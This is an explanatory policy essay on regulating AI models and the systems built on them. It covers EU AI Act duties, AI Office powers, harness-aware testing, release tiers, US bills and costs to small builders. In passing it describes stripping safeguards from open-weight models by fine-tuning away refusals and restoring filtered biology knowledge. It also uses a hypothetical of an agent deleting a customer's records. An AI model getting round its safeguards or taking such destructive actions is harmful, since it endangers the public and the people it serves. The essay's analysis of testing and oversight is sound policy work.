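PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that when one company develops a model and another builds it into a system for the EU market, the developer keeps the duties for the model and the other company takes on those for the system. A bank whose assistant runs on a rented core model would be responsible for the assistant, and the model's provider would have to give the bank documentation on the model's abilities, limits and technical requirements.

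The duties for a system depend mostly on how it is used. If the bank used its assistant to assess people's creditworthiness, the Act would class the assistant as high-risk and impose much stricter requirements. The Omnibus postponed these requirements from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. So the Act's safety duties already apply to the most heavily trained models but not yet to high-risk systems.

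A builder can become the provider of a model by retraining it, but not by adding search or a harness. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rule of thumb is that the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The new provider has to document only what it changed. Anysphere, for example, would become a provider of the model it built on Moonshot's base only if its extra training was very extensive.

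A third is a high bar for changes that affect safety. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues used to restore filtered biology knowledge took about 0.06% of the original training data, so the rule of thumb allows over 500 times as much. The Commission could still decide that such a change significantly raised the systemic risk, since the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But someone who removes a model's safeguards for criminal purposes is unlikely to file the required paperwork.

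### What the Commission can examine

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand documents, order independent evaluations and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The European Commission's *Article 92* page adds that evaluators can get access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

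Detailed procedures came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An earlier draft, described in MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, also covered model weights and the computers that host them. Evaluators need the weights to remove a closed model's refusals and measure what remains.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over systems. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, the office alone supervises a system if the same corporate group developed both the system and its model, except in some specially regulated sectors. According to Orrick, this exclusive supervision also covers systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The office receives reports of serious incidents with these systems and can inspect them remotely or on site.

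The AI Office can therefore examine ChatGPT together with the OpenAI models inside it. A national authority would normally supervise the bank's assistant, and the AI Office would remain responsible for its core model. The two regulators would have to share what they find, or both could miss a danger that arises only when the parts work together.

### What a test of a system requires

A tester should give the model the strongest tools a plausible user could get. For a cyber test, that might be a code interpreter, published security fixes and a harness built for finding flaws. For biology, it might include specialised models and data that are public. Which users are plausible depends on the danger, and this affects the choice of tools because a government can build better ones than a lone criminal.

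Testers also have to say which harness they used. Zhang and colleagues describe two valid ways to compare models. A locked-harness test runs every model in the same harness, and a factorial test runs every model in every harness. The table uses invented numbers to show the percentage of attempts in which each model completes a dangerous task.

| Model | Plain harness | Strong harness |
|---|---|---|
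| A | 10 | 40 |
| B | 20 | 25 |

A test locked to the plain harness would make B look more dangerous, although A is much more dangerous in the strong harness. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar reversal in a coding test, where adding a single search agent changed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers benefit from knowing how much of the variation comes from the model, the harness and the particular pairing, but the highest plausible figure, here 40%, matters most for a decision about release.

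Tests also need enough attempts. If a system completes a dangerous task 2% of the time and its attempts are independent, a tester who makes 20 attempts has a 67% chance of seeing no successes (0.98^20). An attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

An open-weight model needs a further test with its safeguards removed, because users can remove them. The tester should fine-tune away the refusals, try to restore any knowledge the developer filtered out, and then connect the tools. O'Brien and colleagues did part of this when they combined fine-tuning with biology papers in the model's context, and none of their safeguards held. A useful report would state how much money, data and skill the testers had, because safeguards that survive a $50 attack may still fail against a $50,000 one.

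### Testing again after release

These results go out of date as tools improve. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, but not when someone else builds a better harness for an existing model, because the model itself hasn't changed. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and they could use that review to repeat their tests with current tools.

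For a closed model, the developer can run the new tests and act on the results. Anyone with enough computing power can run them on an open-weight model. AISI has already tested several Chinese models this way, and the AI Office can order an evaluation of a model on the EU market. Universities and security companies could also run the tests if someone paid for the computers. A public body could choose a few widely used open-weight models and retest them every six months, or sooner when a much better harness appears.

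None of these testers can withdraw a model's weights after release, but an early warning from them would help software companies fix flaws and suppliers of dangerous materials tighten their checks. It would also show the next developer what people can already do, which is necessary for estimating marginal risk.

### Release schemes beyond open and closed

The choice between publishing the weights and keeping them private leaves out much of what decides who can use a model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, a group that includes Trask, judge access in three ways:

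- **Resourcing** is the cost of the computers needed to run or adapt the model.
- **Technical usability** is how much skill someone needs, which a simple chat window can reduce almost to nothing.
- **Utility** is how well the model suits the user, for example whether it works in their language.

Their comparison of four leading models from early 2025 shows why this matters. The chips needed to run Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000, and those for DeepSeek v3, also open-weight, cost about $256,000. Anyone could use the closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet through its API for $15 per million output tokens, slightly less than the $16 for a hosted copy of Llama. The closed model was easier to get for someone who had only a laptop and didn't want to alter the model. These prices are out of date, but the method still works.

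A harness can widen access to a model long after its release, without any change in the developer's release decision. A free program that downloads a model, sets it up and adds tools makes the model available to people who could never have done this themselves, including criminals with little technical skill.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose releasing models in tiers, with more openness for those that developers have shown to be safe. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other researchers could work with it in a sandbox without receiving the weights. AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds and testing methods.

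Solaiman and colleagues' measures complement the tiers because they could show how many people a given tier would reach. But a single approved researcher could permanently move a model to the most open tier by leaking its weights, and a model that is safe when it enters a tier could be unsafe two years later with better tools. The sandbox is less vulnerable to both problems because its operator can add restrictions or close it.

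In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that policymakers should judge the openness of each component separately, including data, computing power, system prompts and operating records. They criticise the AI Act for easing the rules on models whose weights, design and usage information are public, without requiring open training data. The criticism is fair, though these providers still have to publish a summary of that data. The proposal is useful for modular systems because a developer could publish a core model while restricting a specialised database or biological tool.

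### The main US proposals

The United States has no federal law of this kind. Several states have passed or proposed their own, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that they are converging on published safety frameworks like California's. Three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. They would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in emphasis. The table also includes a proposed ban, described in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, and the voluntary review that a June executive order called for.

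| Proposal | Mainly regulates | Distinctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The model | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The model | Outlaws superintelligent AI and systems with listed warning traits |
| MONITOR Act | Its release | Approval before an advanced model comes out |
| Voluntary federal review | Its release | Government access up to 30 days before release |
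| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Its actions | Developers liable for unintended actions that harm others |

Under rules on release, a model is tested while its developer can still change its mind, which is especially useful for open weights. But reviewers can try only the tools that exist at the time. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary review, so it is unclear what the review tests. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argues that the review is not entirely voluntary, pointing to the government's use of export controls against Anthropic's models in June.

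Liability for actions covers the whole system, since the harm is the same whichever part made it possible. Deciding who pays is difficult. If a builder gives a model permission to delete files and it deletes a customer's records, the model's developer may reasonably say that the builder should have required approval. If several companies have retrained an open-weight model, a court might struggle even to establish whose training caused the action. The SAFE AI Act also has rules for developers, including government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

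### The burden on small builders

The obvious objection to regulating whole systems is that the duties would fall on far more people. Only a few companies can train a model with 10^26 operations, but almost any programmer can connect an existing model to a search engine. Suppose a proper safety test costs $50,000. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion, and 10% for one that takes in $500,000. Large developers could then gain customers simply because they can afford the tests.

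California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", though they accepted that those companies' models might one day need rules too. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends this approach and warns about states that choose which companies to cover by different criteria. A Michigan bill, for example, uses spending instead of compute, and covers anyone who spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. If ten states each chose their own definition, a small company would need a lawyer to find out which laws applied to it.

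One answer is to scale a company's duties to its size. The Omnibus gives European firms with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover simpler paperwork and adjusted limits on fines. This makes compliance cheaper, but a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its systems are, because a team of three can give an agent access to a power station's controls.

It makes more sense to base the duties on what the system is allowed to do. An assistant that can only look things up needs little oversight, but one that can move money, run attacks on networks or order biological materials needs a proper test, whoever built it. Builders could also share the cost of testing. If 100 of them use the same core model and harness, one $50,000 test of that combination costs each of them $500, and each then has to test only what it added. Testing the additions could still be a lot of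 work for a builder who adds ten tools that interact. The bank's mortgage assistant, which reads one customer's notes and can't move money, would need little more than a list of its tools and permissions.
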